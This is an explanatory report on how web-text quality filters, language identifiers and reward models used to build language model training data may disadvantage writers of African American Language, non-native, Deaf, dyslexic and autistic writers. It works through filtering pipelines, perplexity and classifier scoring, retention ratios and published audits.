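# Do Quality Filters on Writing Style Exclude Neurodivergent and Nonstandard Writers?

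## What the filters do and whose writing is at issue

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large collection of documents, called its training corpus. Most of these documents come from the public web, and developers use only a fraction of what they collect. A quality filter is a rule or model that scores documents and determines which ones enter the corpus. Later in training, a reward model scores the language model's answers, and the language model learns to produce answers that score highly.

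Both kinds of score can depend on spelling, grammar and word choice as well as content. Some people's writing differs from the standard in regular ways, and the question is whether the scores put them at a systematic disadvantage. Researchers have tested this far more thoroughly for dialect than for autistic or dyslexic writers. Most of the dialect work concerns African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use, and findings about one group may not hold for another.

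### From web page to trained model

A home cook publishes a blog post explaining how to fry catfish. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, fetches it along with billions of other pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the archive at around 250 billion pages, with three to five billion more added each month. The next steps depend on the developer. This section follows the post through the steps described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), because the report gives counts for nearly every step.

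Ai2 started with 252.6 billion documents and first filtered them with simple rules. One rule checks each web address against a blocklist of spam and adult sites. Others drop pages that are very short or very long, that contain too many symbols, or that repeat themselves. The length rule alone removed 40 percent of the pool, and the symbol rule another 22 percent. A small classifier then estimates how likely it is that each page is in English, and Ai2 set the threshold at 0.65. Other developers run this check earlier and set a lower threshold. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus from the chip maker NVIDIA that was filtered with the same classifier at a threshold of 0.3. Ai2's last rule drops any page that has fewer than five sentences, or in which a fifth or more of the sentences look suspect, for instance because so many words have capitals. A page by a cook who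 types without full stops might fail this rule, depending on how the software splits sentences.

About 38.7 billion documents survived all this, and the removal of duplicates cut them to 9.7 billion.

The post next gets a quality score from a classifier that Ai2 trained to distinguish a reference corpus, used as the example of high-quality text, from 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text. The reference corpus held instructions and answers for AI assistants, explanations from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, and chats with chatbots. A page scores well if it resembles this corpus. Ai2 then ranked pages within each of 24 topics, so the catfish post is ranked only against other food writing, and split each topic into twenty quality bands. The band helps determine how many copies of the post go into training. In one example from the report, the bottom 40 percent of pages are dropped and the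 top 5 percent appear seven times.

A toxicity filter removes text that a word list or classifier marks as offensive or harmful. Ai2's blocklist does a little of this filtering at the start. The developers of Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities, made it a separate stage. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, trained toxicity classifiers for nine languages and removed the 5 percent of documents in each language with the highest scores. Because the share is fixed, the filter removes 5 percent regardless of how much abuse a language's pages contain. The team exempted some corpora, including one already filtered by a score for educational value.

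Next comes pretraining, the long phase in which the model learns to predict text, and then a shorter phase in which it learns to answer people. In this shorter phase, people or another model compare two of the model's answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model learns from many such judgments to score any answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The cook's post is no longer being judged, but the scoring can still affect whether the model writes the way the cook does, because a model whose answers in a dialect score low will learn to avoid that dialect.

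### The filters of 2025 and 2026

Two corpora from 2024, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, established the approach that later filters followed. Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu by scoring web pages for educational value. A large language model grades a sample of pages on a five-point scale, and a much smaller model learns to predict the grades for the rest, according to *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea, 2025), which adapts the method to Romanian. DCLM uses the kind of classifier that Ai2 later copied, with instruction data and popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five as its reference corpus. Ai2 took the web pages for its previous model, OLMo 2, directly from DCLM's top-scoring tenth, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model was trained on.

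Su and colleagues at NVIDIA thought both corpora were filtered too severely, since discarding around 90 percent of the data leaves too little fresh text for a long training run. Their corpus, Nemotron-CC, deletes far less. It runs three classifiers, gives each page the highest of its three scores and sorts the pages into five tiers. A language model also rewrites the lowest tier in the style of Wikipedia. NVIDIA applied the same recipe to web crawls from 2025 for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). But developers who download the corpus can filter it further. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) repeated the top tier three times, used the second tier once, and left out the middle tier, which is the largest.

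Apertus was trained on several of these sources, with stricter filtering as training went on. For twenty widely used languages besides English, its team first kept the highest-scoring third of pages. For the remaining languages, roughly 1,800, the team kept a random third without using a quality score.

| Corpus | What earns a high score | Share kept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational value | About 10%, or 33% in a looser version | Hernández-Cano and colleagues |
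| DCLM-Baseline | Likeness to instruction data and forum explanations | 10% | *OLMo-Detect* |
| Nemotron-CC | A high score from any one of three classifiers | All five tiers; the top two hold 24% of tokens | Su and colleagues |
| Web pages in Olmo 3 | Likeness to instruction data, forum explanations and chats | About a third of pages | *Olmo 3* |
| Apertus, twenty languages | Structured text, rich in knowledge | 33%, later 10% | Hernández-Cano and colleagues |

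The shares are not directly comparable because each has a different starting point. (A token, the unit in the Nemotron-CC row, is a word or part of one.) DCLM's tenth is a share of the pages left after the rules were applied and duplicates removed. Olmo 3's third also reflects a decision to favor some topics, especially science and software. The 3.15 billion web pages in Olmo 3's final mix are little more than 1 percent of everything Ai2 began with, including duplicates. Olmo 3 is no longer Ai2's newest release; *Introducing Olmicro*, dated November 30, 2026, presents five smaller models for research.

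Developers filter web text because every page takes computing time and because models trained on filtered text do better on tests. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Spanish web text with and without a filter. The better of the two filters they tried raised the model's average over seven benchmarks from 36.35 to 38.55 percent, a modest but real gain. "Quality" here means usefulness for pretraining. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines it as a classifier's prediction of that usefulness, which it treats as a stand-in for benchmark results, and makes no claim about the merit of the page itself.

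Filters can also disagree. Su and colleagues combined a conventional set of rules with an older kind of filter that scores perplexity (how badly a language model predicts a text), and the combination removed 18 percent of the text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly. Developers make assumptions, too, when they choose examples of what a filter should avoid. Turki and colleagues used random web text, assuming that it is mostly "boilerplate, informal prose, or noise", though a great many people write informal prose.

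The developers of all these corpora publish their methods. As Albalak and colleagues note, many of the organizations that know most about selecting data do not publish theirs, so results on open corpora may or may not carry over to the largest commercial models.

### The writers

Dialect speakers use a variety of a language with its own regular grammar. In African American Language (AAL), *she be working* means that she works regularly, and *she working* means that she is working now. Mainstream American English, the variety that schools and publishers treat as standard, does not mark this difference by using or omitting *be*.

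Non-native writers carry habits over from another language. Someone who grew up with Russian, which has no articles, may write *I bought new car*. Similarly, many Deaf writers have a sign language as their first language and learned English largely from print. *My sister doctor* follows American Sign Language, which has no verb "to be". Other deaf people grew up with spoken English, and their writing may show no influence from a sign language.

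Dyslexia, a difficulty with reading and spelling, can lead a person to write *definately* or to spell the same word two ways in one paragraph. Aphasia is a loss of language after a stroke or other brain injury, and a person with it may write only the words that carry the content, as in *Tuesday hospital wife drive*. Autism has no comparable sign in spelling or grammar. Some autistic people prefer very exact statements, such as *I will arrive between 14:05 and 14:10* rather than *see you around two*, but many do not.

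"Neurodivergent" describes a mind that works differently from most people's, and covers autism, dyslexia and ADHD. It does not cover second-language English, deafness as such, or dialect, which comes from community and upbringing. Usage varies on whether it includes aphasia, which people acquire.

There is as much variety within each group. An AAL speaker may text in AAL and write job applications in mainstream English, and a dyslexic novelist with a spell-checker and an editor may publish prose with no trace of dyslexia. The groups also overlap, since one person can be Black, Deaf and dyslexic. AAL has stable features that researchers can count in a corpus, while a page by an autistic author usually carries no sign that the author is autistic unless they mention it. That is probably one reason studies of dialect are so much more common.

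### What counts as exclusion

Albalak and colleagues distinguish a page's score from the rule that turns the score into a number of copies. A page given zero copies is removed, which is exclusion in the strict sense. A page that enters once while others enter seven times is still in the corpus but has less weight. A low score from a reward model removes no one's text, but it discourages the language model from writing in that style. Nemotron-CC's rewriting falls somewhere in between, since a page rewritten in Wikipedia style may keep the catfish recipe but lose the cook's way of telling it.

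Writing by members of a group also differs from writing about the group, and a corpus could contain thousands of pages about Deaf people but almost none by them. A newspaper feature about autism may be written entirely in standard prose, while an autistic gardener's post about roses may never mention autism. Toxicity filters are a particular risk to writing about a group, because it names the group and sometimes describes abuse. Quality filters affect writing by the group's members more.

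A difference is systematic when it recurs in the same direction, whether or not anyone intended it. Filters often discard good pages by accident, so one lost page is not evidence of a systematic difference. Apertus discards two thirds of the pages at random in some languages, and its quality filter discards the same share in others. The random draw creates no systematic difference, because apart from chance it removes the same share of pages from every kind of writer.

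The retention rate is the share of a group's documents that a filter keeps. The retention ratio is that rate divided by the rate of a comparison group, so 1 means parity. If a filter keeps 100 of every 1,000 pages in mainstream American English and 60 of every 1,000 in AAL, the rates are 10 and 6 percent, and the ratio is 0.6. When filters run one after another, the ratios at each stage multiply, so three stages at 0.9 each leave an overall ratio of 0.73, even though the gap at any one stage might look trivial. A ratio below 1 does not establish the cause of the gap, because the two sets of pages may differ in topic, length or source as well as in dialect.

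The retention ratio can also miss differences in how often the kept pages are repeated. Suppose a filter keeps 60 percent of each group's pages, with seven copies of each page in the top band and one copy of each of the others. If 5 percent of the first group's pages reach the top band, that group averages 0.90 copies per original page. If only 1 percent of the second group's pages reach it, that group averages 0.66. The retention ratio is exactly 1, but the model trains on about a quarter fewer copies per original page from the second group.

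## How a score for style can exclude a group of writers

A quality filter scores a page's text without information about who wrote it. If one group's pages score lower on average, the cause must be the text's topic, length, format or style. Comparing two versions of the same page, one in mainstream American English and one in African American Language (AAL), isolates the effect of style. The gap between their scores and the strictness of the cutoff determine how often the filter drops only the AAL version.

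### Perplexity

A language model gives each token in a text a probability, based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability of token w_i given everything before it. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1. The perplexity is 10, the same as if every token had a probability of one in ten. If the last token has a probability of 0.001 instead, perplexity rises to 32. One improbable token has less effect on a long page, so the frequency of such tokens matters more. If one token in ten is a hundred times less probable than its standard counterpart, and nothing else changes, the page's perplexity rises by 58 percent.

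*CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) scores web pages by perplexity. For each of 48 languages, it uses a 5-gram model trained on Wikipedia, which predicts each token from the four before it. The model relies on counts of the sequences in its training text, and uses shorter sequences when the longer ones are missing. Low perplexity means that a page resembles Wikipedia. CCNet sorts the pages in each language by this score and splits them into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail.

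Style affects the score because the model's probabilities come from counts of word sequences in Wikipedia. Phrases like *she be working* are presumably much rarer there than phrases like *she is working*, so the model gives *be* a low probability after *she*. The misspelling *definately* is split into fragments that rarely follow one another. In *I bought new car*, an adjective appears where an article is more common. The score treats a regular feature of a dialect the same way as a typing error because both are rare in Wikipedia.

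Wenzek and colleagues found that news and other well-written text mostly landed in the head, and that lists of keywords scored badly, as they had hoped. But the tail also held valid text whose vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's, including blog comments that read like speech and forums full of specialist jargon. The team decided not to delete anything based on the score, though other developers do use such scores to remove pages. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), an audit of ten filters, lists the usual cutoffs as the boundaries between CCNet's thirds, which means keeping either one third of the pages or two. The method is still in use. *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026) describes a corpus filtered with rules and a 5-gram model of a balanced Latvian corpus.

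*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) measured the gap for AAL on reasoning problems that exist in both AAL and mainstream American English. It tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 1 and 12 billion parameters. The AAL versions were harder for all nine to predict. Loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity and is measured in nats, was higher on the AAL versions by about 0.56 nats per token on average, and by 0.47 to 0.66 depending on the model. An increase of 0.56 nats multiplies perplexity by about 1.75, so if the mainstream version of a problem has a perplexity of 20, the AAL version would have one of about 35.

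None of these modern models is the filter, though. Yang did not test a 5-gram model trained only on Wikipedia, which has seen much less informal writing and could well have a wider gap. Reasoning problems are also unlike most web pages. The difference is larger on tweets. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that a model trained on FineWeb, the corpus from which Hugging Face selected FineWeb-Edu, had a perplexity of 247 on tweets labelled African American, 2.5 times its perplexity of 99 on tweets labelled white. However, the tweets are not matched pairs and may differ in subject as well as dialect.

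Changing the score can change which writers are at risk of exclusion. In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that perplexity is slow to compute and unreliable on unfamiliar text. They instead filter pages using only the mean and spread of how often each page's tokens appear in the corpus. A misspelling such as *definately* would probably still affect a page's score, but *she be working* would hardly affect it, because all three words are common and the filter ignores their order.

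### Classifiers

A classifier learns the difference between good and ordinary pages from examples. OpenAI built an influential one for GPT-3, which it described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The positive examples came from Wikipedia, books and a collection of curated web pages, and the negative examples were unfiltered pages from Common Crawl. The classifier is a logistic regression:

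$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots)}}$$

Each x records how often a particular word or short sequence of words occurs on the page, and each w is a weight that the classifier learns. Words and sequences that are more common in the reference corpus than in the random pages tend to get positive weights, and those that are less common tend to get negative ones. If dialect forms are rarer in Wikipedia and published books than on the open web, they will lower a page's score, even though nobody gave the classifier a rule about dialect.

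In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt OpenAI's unreleased classifier from its description, using 240 million words of reference text and 240 million of ordinary web text. The copy distinguished the two kinds of text with 91.7 percent accuracy. The team then scored 10,000 opinion pieces from American high school newspapers and estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed. Using *I*, *we* or *you* lowered an article's score by about 5 percentage points, and doubling its length raised the score by about 9. Topic had a much larger effect. Compared with an article about food, one about sports scored 25 points higher and one about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 points higher.

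So style affects the score, but a chatty article about an election could easily score higher than a formal one about restaurants because of its topic. Lucy and colleagues likewise found that some quality classifiers behave like topic filters. Correcting the score for style alone might therefore not close a gap between two groups of writers.

The preferred style also depends on the examples. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced the DCLM corpus, compared several filtering methods, including perplexity, and got the best results from a fast classifier of this general kind. The classifier's reference corpus was the mix of instructions and forum explanations that later developers copied. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that such text is very different from an encyclopedia or a book. An informal explanation that addresses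 the reader as "you" might score well under DCLM's filter and badly under GPT-3's. Favoring informal text would not necessarily help an AAL speaker, because text can be informal and still be in mainstream English, and much of DCLM's instruction data is synthetic.

FineWeb-Edu's filter is a small regression model trained on grades instead of a reference corpus. Meta's language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct graded 460,000 web pages to produce them. In *From Data to Device*, Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) built the same kind of filter for German from 1.4 million graded documents. Style affects the grades through the instructions given to the grading model. In Hugging Face's version, a page can earn two points even if its writing is disorganized and incoherent, but it must be coherent to earn a third and have "a clear and consistent writing style" to earn a fourth. Hugging Face kept pages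 with at least three points, so a page had to be judged coherent to be included. If the grading model mistakes AAL grammar or dyslexic spelling for incoherence, the page may score too low to be kept. The corpus's documentation leaves open whether this happens, since its analysis of bias covers gender, religion and age.

This kind of filter may have a smaller dialect gap because its regression model works on an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, rather than counting words directly. Yang compared matched texts using a different embedding model, on a scale where identical texts score 1. AAL tweets and their mainstream rewrites scored 0.92, and sentences that software had converted into various dialects scored above 0.98, while unrelated texts averaged 0.41. The embedding therefore changed little when only the dialect changed, but a classifier may still be able to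 use that small change. When Yang trained a simple classifier on the internal states of nine language models, the classifier distinguished AAL from mainstream English at least 99 percent of the time. If the grading model gives AAL lower scores, the regression model could learn to do so too.

### From a gap in scores to missing pages

Suppose that scores in both groups follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, and that one group's mean is half a standard deviation lower. A random page from the lower-scoring group would still score higher than a random page from the other group 36 percent of the time, so the groups' scores overlap a great deal.

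A cutoff that keeps two thirds of the comparison group lies 0.43 standard deviations below that group's mean and 0.07 above the lower-scoring group's mean. The filter then keeps 47 percent of the lower-scoring group, so the retention ratio is 0.47 divided by 0.67, or about 0.71. If the filter keeps only a tenth of the comparison group, the cutoff rises to 1.28 standard deviations above that group's mean and 1.78 above the lower-scoring group's. The filter then keeps only 3.7 percent of the lower-scoring group, and the ratio falls to about 0.37, even though the writing is the same.

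| Share of the comparison group kept | Retention ratio, gap of 0.2 standard deviations | Retention ratio, gap of 0.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| One third | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| One tenth | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| One twentieth | 0.65 | 0.32 |

The last row applies to a top band like the one in Olmo 3, whose pages are repeated most often.

The half standard deviation is only an illustration. The effect sizes of 2.1 to 2.6 standard deviations that Yang reports can't replace it, because they divide the gap by how much it varies between matched pairs, which is little. The effect of a cutoff depends on how much scores vary across the whole web, which is likely to be far more. For 0.56 nats to equal half a standard deviation, the logarithm of perplexity would need a standard deviation of about 1.1 nats across web pages.

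The calculation also assumes that both groups' scores are equally spread, and the result depends heavily on this when the cutoff is strict. With the same gap of 0.5 and a cutoff at a tenth, the ratio rises from 0.37 to 0.69 if the lower-scoring group's spread is a fifth wider, and drops to 0.13 if it is a fifth narrower. A group's average score alone is therefore a poor guide to how many pages it loses.

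OpenAI selected pages partly at random instead of using a hard cutoff. It kept a page if a random number, drawn from a Pareto distribution, was greater than 1 minus the page's score. Most draws are small, so the rule favors high-scoring pages but occasionally keeps low-scoring ones. At OpenAI's setting, the chance of being kept is 42 percent for a score of 0.9, 19 percent for 0.8 and 0.2 percent for zero. A few unusual pages therefore get through, but a small drop in score can still halve a page's chances. *The Pile* (2021), an open corpus, used the same rule with a less strict setting, which raises the chances to 75 percent at 0.9 and 58 percent at 0.8. Its filter kept 24 percent of pages, compared with the 6 percent that OpenAI's setting would have kept.

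### Several filters at once

Multiplying the retention ratios of successive filters gives the exact overall ratio if each ratio is measured on the pages that survived the previous filter. If an auditor instead tests every filter on the original pool, multiplying the ratios assumes that the filters are independent within each group, meaning that pages that pass one filter are no more or less likely than other pages to pass the next.

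Suppose a perplexity filter has a ratio of 0.71 and a classifier has a ratio of 0.37. If they are independent, the combined ratio is just over 0.26. If both rank pages in the same order, every page that passes the classifier's stricter cutoff also passes the perplexity filter, so the combined ratio stays at 0.37. Real filters probably fall somewhere in between.

Su and colleagues ran the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on the same web crawl. Of the pages that at least one classifier rated highly, only 10 percent got a high rating from both. Their counts imply that DCLM's classifier picked 22 percent of the pages that FineWeb-Edu's picked. Chance alone would give roughly 11 percent, the share of all text that DCLM's classifier rates highly. The two classifiers are therefore only loosely related, and multiplying their ratios would be a better approximation than treating them as a single filter.

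Su and colleagues give each page the highest of its three classifier scores instead of running the classifiers in sequence, so a page needs only one good score. Suppose three independent classifiers each select a tenth of the comparison group and have the same gap of half a standard deviation between the groups. Together they select 27 percent of the comparison group and 11 percent of the lower-scoring group, a ratio of 0.40, compared with 0.05 if they ran in sequence. Taking the highest score prevents the losses from compounding, but hardly improves on a single classifier's 0.37 when all three share a bias. If one of them had no gap, the ratio would rise to 0.61, so adding a classifier helps most when it gives high scores to a different kind of writing.

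### Writers who benefit

A perplexity filter would therefore favor some people with unusual writing. It rewards formulaic prose, which has low perplexity, such as a sentence giving a village's district and population. A learner of English who keeps to short sentences and common words may score better than a native speaker with an inventive style, though a learner who leaves out articles may score worse.

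Some detectors of machine-written text flag low perplexity rather than high, because language models tend to produce words that a language model would predict. The careful learner's page might therefore pass the quality filter but be wrongly flagged as the work of a chatbot, while a page in AAL might fail the filter but not be flagged by the detector. Evidence that detectors misjudge non-native writers therefore does not show that quality filters exclude them. If anything, it suggests the opposite. Detectors and filters only tend to differ in this way, since they may use very different language models, and classifiers do not measure perplexity at all.

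A few filters remove text that scores at either extreme. *SynthCoder* (2025), a project on completing computer code, discards the 5 percent of examples with the highest perplexity as likely errors and the 5 percent with the lowest as material the model has already learned. A similar rule for prose could remove both a language learner's plain sentences and writing in dialect.

The theory makes no prediction about autistic writers as a group, because a very exact sentence could have high or low perplexity depending on its words. It predicts a penalty for dyslexic writers only where misspellings remain in the published text.

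### Rewriting the pages that score badly

Some developers have a language model rewrite low-scoring pages, which keeps information that a filter would discard. Su and colleagues rewrote 403 billion tokens from their lowest tier in the style of Wikipedia, producing 336 billion tokens. A model trained with the rewritten pages averaged 54.0 percent on ten tests, compared with 52.5 percent for an otherwise identical model trained with the originals. They did not check whether the rewrites were faithful to the originals, and they list a loss of diversity among the risks.

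Rewriting a dialect speaker's text erases its style and may also change its content. A good paraphrase of *she be working* is *she works regularly*. A model that misinterprets the construction might write *she is working*, which loses the meaning that she works regularly. An audit that counts pages could record the page as kept in either case.

*Recycling the Web* (2025) uses a model to write improved versions of documents that a filter has discarded. *RePro* (2025) trains its rewriting model to be faithful to the source, then runs the new text through the quality filter again, so a rewrite that stayed close to an unusual style could still fail. *BeyondWeb* (2025) recommends matching the style to the model's eventual use and rewriting good pages rather than poor ones, which leaves out low-scoring writers.

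The practice continued in 2026, when Gold and colleagues took 84 billion tokens of German text that had scored just below their cutoff and used a model to rewrite each document as a passage from an expert textbook, a children's textbook or a blog. The output was 13 percent shorter, and the authors think the model probably left out repetitive, colloquial and non-educational content. Models trained on the rewritten text did about as well on German tests as models trained on pages above the cutoff.

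Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, changed the original prose the most. Their corpus, FinePhrase, holds 486 billion tokens of web text rewritten as tables, tutorials, math problems and lists of questions and answers. In one experiment, a model trained half on high-scoring pages and half on low-scoring pages rewritten as tutorials averaged 12.99 on twelve benchmarks, compared with 11.82 for a model trained only on the high-scoring pages. Part of that gain comes from the tutorial format, which also helped when the source pages were good, but the low-scoring pages evidently contained useful training material.

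In the same experiments, models trained only on rewritten text did worse than models also trained on ordinary web pages, and Niklaus and colleagues conclude that rewriting reduces the linguistic diversity of natural text. Their standard remedy was to add original pages. By default, those pages came from the set that FineWeb-Edu's classifier had scored 4 or 5, so they could restore only the variety found in pages that had passed the filter.

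## Tests of quality filters on text whose authors are known

Web pages rarely identify their authors well enough to compare how often filters keep text from different groups. To test whether filters favor writers from particular places and backgrounds, Gururangan and colleagues used American high school newspapers, which have an address, and Lucy and colleagues used websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. Neither study has data on which authors speak AAL or are autistic, dyslexic or Deaf, so both provide only indirect evidence about those groups.

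### School newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues downloaded articles from school newspapers that shared a website template. These included 910,000 articles from 1,410 high schools, published from 2010 to 2019. The team scored these high school articles from 0 to 1 with its copy of the GPT-3 classifier and linked each school to census figures for its ZIP code or county. It then used a regression on 968 of the schools to estimate how a school's average score changes with one characteristic when the others stay the same.

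| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −6.9 |
| All local adults have a college degree, instead of none | +5.9 |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 |

All five effects are statistically significant but modest. The first two rows compare extremes that are very rare. An increase of 14 percentage points in urban residents, or 17 percentage points in graduates, raises the average score by one point. Together, all the characteristics explain 14 percent of the variation between schools (R-squared = 0.14).

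The effects add up. The regression predicts an average score about 12 points higher for a school in a wholly urban county where 60 percent of adults have degrees than for one in a wholly rural county where 15 percent do and homes cost a quarter as much. The study reports scores, not retention rates, but under OpenAI's selection rule a 12-point difference could about double an article's chance of entering the corpus. An article that scores 0.30 has a 0.8 percent chance, and one that scores 0.42 has a 1.6 percent chance.

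When the team added each school's racial makeup to the regression, home values no longer had a significant effect, and neither the share of Black students nor the share of Hispanic students had one. This does not test the filter on AAL, because a school's makeup does not show who writes for its newspaper, and students who speak AAL may well write their articles in mainstream English. When the team instead added the Republican share of the 2016 vote, both home values and the rural share lost significance. Rural counties tend to vote Republican, and the regression cannot separate the two effects. Of the three main characteristics, education was the most robust to these additions.

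The sample probably leaves out the poorest schools, which may have no newspaper website. Teachers also edit some of the articles, which could hide differences in how students write.

### Comparisons with other standards of quality

If the classifier's score measured quality in the ordinary sense, it should agree at least roughly with other judgments of good writing. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable, and found no significant difference in scores. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, nonfiction and novels scored well, but poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction.

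The third comparison used 12,100 essays by non-native writers from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), which human examiners had graded. The correlation between the examiners' grades and the classifier's scores was only 0.12, so the grades account for little more than 1 percent of the variation in scores. The essay question mattered far more. An essay with a middling grade scored about 0.06 on the baseline question and about 0.74 on the question of whether advertisements make products seem better than they are. Under OpenAI's rule, the first essay would have a 0.3 percent chance of being kept and the second a 12 percent chance. An essay with a low grade scored only about 4 points below a middling one on the same question.

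This suggests that this classifier, at least, does not heavily penalize learners' mistakes. The sample has no native speakers, so it can't show how the classifier treats non-native writers compared with native ones.

### Websites and their owners

Lucy and colleagues' AboutMe dataset covers a much wider range of writing. It holds 10.3 million English-language websites, each with an "about" page and one other page chosen at random. Software extracted the owner's occupation, location and interests from the "about" page, and the team ran ten filters on the other page. Four are GPT-3-style classifiers with different reference corpora, and a fifth is CCNet's perplexity score. The sixth is a set of rules on length, repetition and symbols that DeepMind wrote for its model Gopher. The remaining four estimate whether a page is in English.

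The Gopher rules removed 31 percent of pages from Eastern Asia, 30 percent from Southern Asia and 29 percent from South-eastern Asia, Western Asia and Northern Africa. They removed 26 percent from Northern Europe, Western Europe and Northern America, and the same share from Central Asia. The rules therefore kept pages from Eastern Asia at 0.93 times the rate for the regions at 26 percent, a small gap for a single filter.

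Lucy and colleagues found that filters kept a larger share of individuals' pages than of organizations' pages. They had expected the reverse, because organizations can pay editors and colloquial language has a poor reputation. The Gopher rules removed 28.3 percent of organizations' pages and 25.9 percent of individuals'. When the GPT-3 classifier kept only the top-scoring tenth of all pages, it kept 15 percent of individuals' pages and 8 percent of organizations'. Subject matter explains part of this difference, since many organizations are shops with lists of products. But within the same topic, individuals' pages usually scored higher under nine of the ten filters, all except a classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites.

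The likely reason is that organizations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, with more "words" that contain no letters. A personal blog consists mostly of sentences. The result is good evidence that filters do not penalize amateur writing as such. It is weaker evidence about people whose sentences are nonstandard, because the individuals in AboutMe have their own websites, and many are artists, designers and writers.

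All five model-based quality filters gave somewhat higher scores to pages by people in more prestigious occupations, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.23, so prestige explains about 3 to 5 percent of the variation between occupations. Salary was related to the results of only two of the ten filters. The largest differences between occupations seem to reflect subject more than status. When the GPT-3 classifier removed the bottom tenth of pages, it removed 33 percent of those by home inspectors and 24 percent of those by realtors, both of whom write about houses. When it kept only the top tenth, it kept 38 percent of pages by news correspondents, whose writing resembles its reference corpus.

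National income made no clear difference either. Average scores from three filters were weakly correlated with a country's gross domestic product, but the correlations were no longer significant without China, which has a very large economy and low-scoring pages.

### Identifying English

The filters that identify English showed the clearest regional differences. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. But CLD2 removed only about 5 percent of all pages, so the relative difference in pages kept was much smaller. If it removed 5 percent of the Northern European pages, it would remove 12 percent of the East Asian ones. It would then keep 95 percent and 88 percent, a retention ratio of 0.93.

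Lucy and colleagues examined paragraphs that these filters had marked as non-English and found two causes. Some were in English but full of names of products, people or places from elsewhere. Others were in another language, because the page gave a translation or its author switched between languages. A shopkeeper in Taipei who writes each paragraph in both Chinese and English could lose the whole page, since developers usually apply one score to a document. Neither cause involves grammar, so the study does not show that filters reject the grammar of varieties such as Indian or Singaporean English.

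The true gap could be wider, because AboutMe includes only pages that fastText, another of the four identifiers, had already scored above 0.5 for English.

*Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) provides an older and more direct test for AAL. It ran the language identifier langid.py on tweets, which classed 13.2 percent of African American tweets as non-English, compared with 7.6 percent of white tweets. The retention ratio is 0.94. Nearly all the rejected tweets were English; in one set of 300, only three were clearly in another language. The gap may be smaller on web pages, because longer pages give an identifier more text to classify.

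Nigerian Pidgin poses a harder problem because it is a separate language that shares much of its vocabulary with English. *Language ID in the Wild* (2020) gives *abeg, you fit help me?* as an informal example that is easy to distinguish from English, while some formal sentences are identical in both languages. An English filter is therefore more likely to drop a Nigerian's informal post than the same person's résumé. English filters are meant to drop Pidgin, but many people mix the two languages, and a filter that scores whole pages cannot keep only the English parts.

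### Separating topic from style

If a filter scores some subjects higher than others, a group that writes less about those subjects can score lower even if its style makes no difference. A simple comparison of group averages then confounds topic with style.

The school regression is open to this objection because it includes no measure of topic. If the share of articles about the election were 10 percentage points higher in urban newspapers, and the share about food 10 points higher in rural ones, the classifier's 35-point advantage for the election over food would produce a gap of 3.5 points, even if students in both places wrote equally formal prose. That gap is half the estimated effect of a wholly rural county.

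Lucy and colleagues sorted the websites into 50 topics and estimated the effect of region while holding topic, page length and type of owner fixed. Topic often had a larger effect than region, especially on the classifiers' scores. The next table combines their coefficients to compare an American page with an otherwise similar Asian page. A positive number means the American page scores higher.

| Filter | American page compared with Asian page, in standard deviations |
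|---|---|
| Classifier, GPT-3's reference corpus | −0.06 |
| Classifier, pages linked from Reddit | +0.04 |
| Classifier, pages cited by Wikipedia | −0.03 |
| Classifier, Wikipedia | −0.16 |
| Perplexity, Wikipedia | +0.15 |
| English identification, fastText | +0.19 |
| English identification, CLD2 | +0.22 |
| English identification, CLD3 | +0.22 |
| English identification, langdetect | +0.10 |

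Three of the four classifiers slightly favor the Asian page. The two filters built on Wikipedia alone give conflicting results, which suggests that the method matters as much as the reference corpus. Unfamiliar names and word sequences may hurt a perplexity score more, though the regression cannot confirm that. All the gaps are small. A gap of 0.2 standard deviations corresponds to a retention ratio of about 0.89 at a lenient cutoff.

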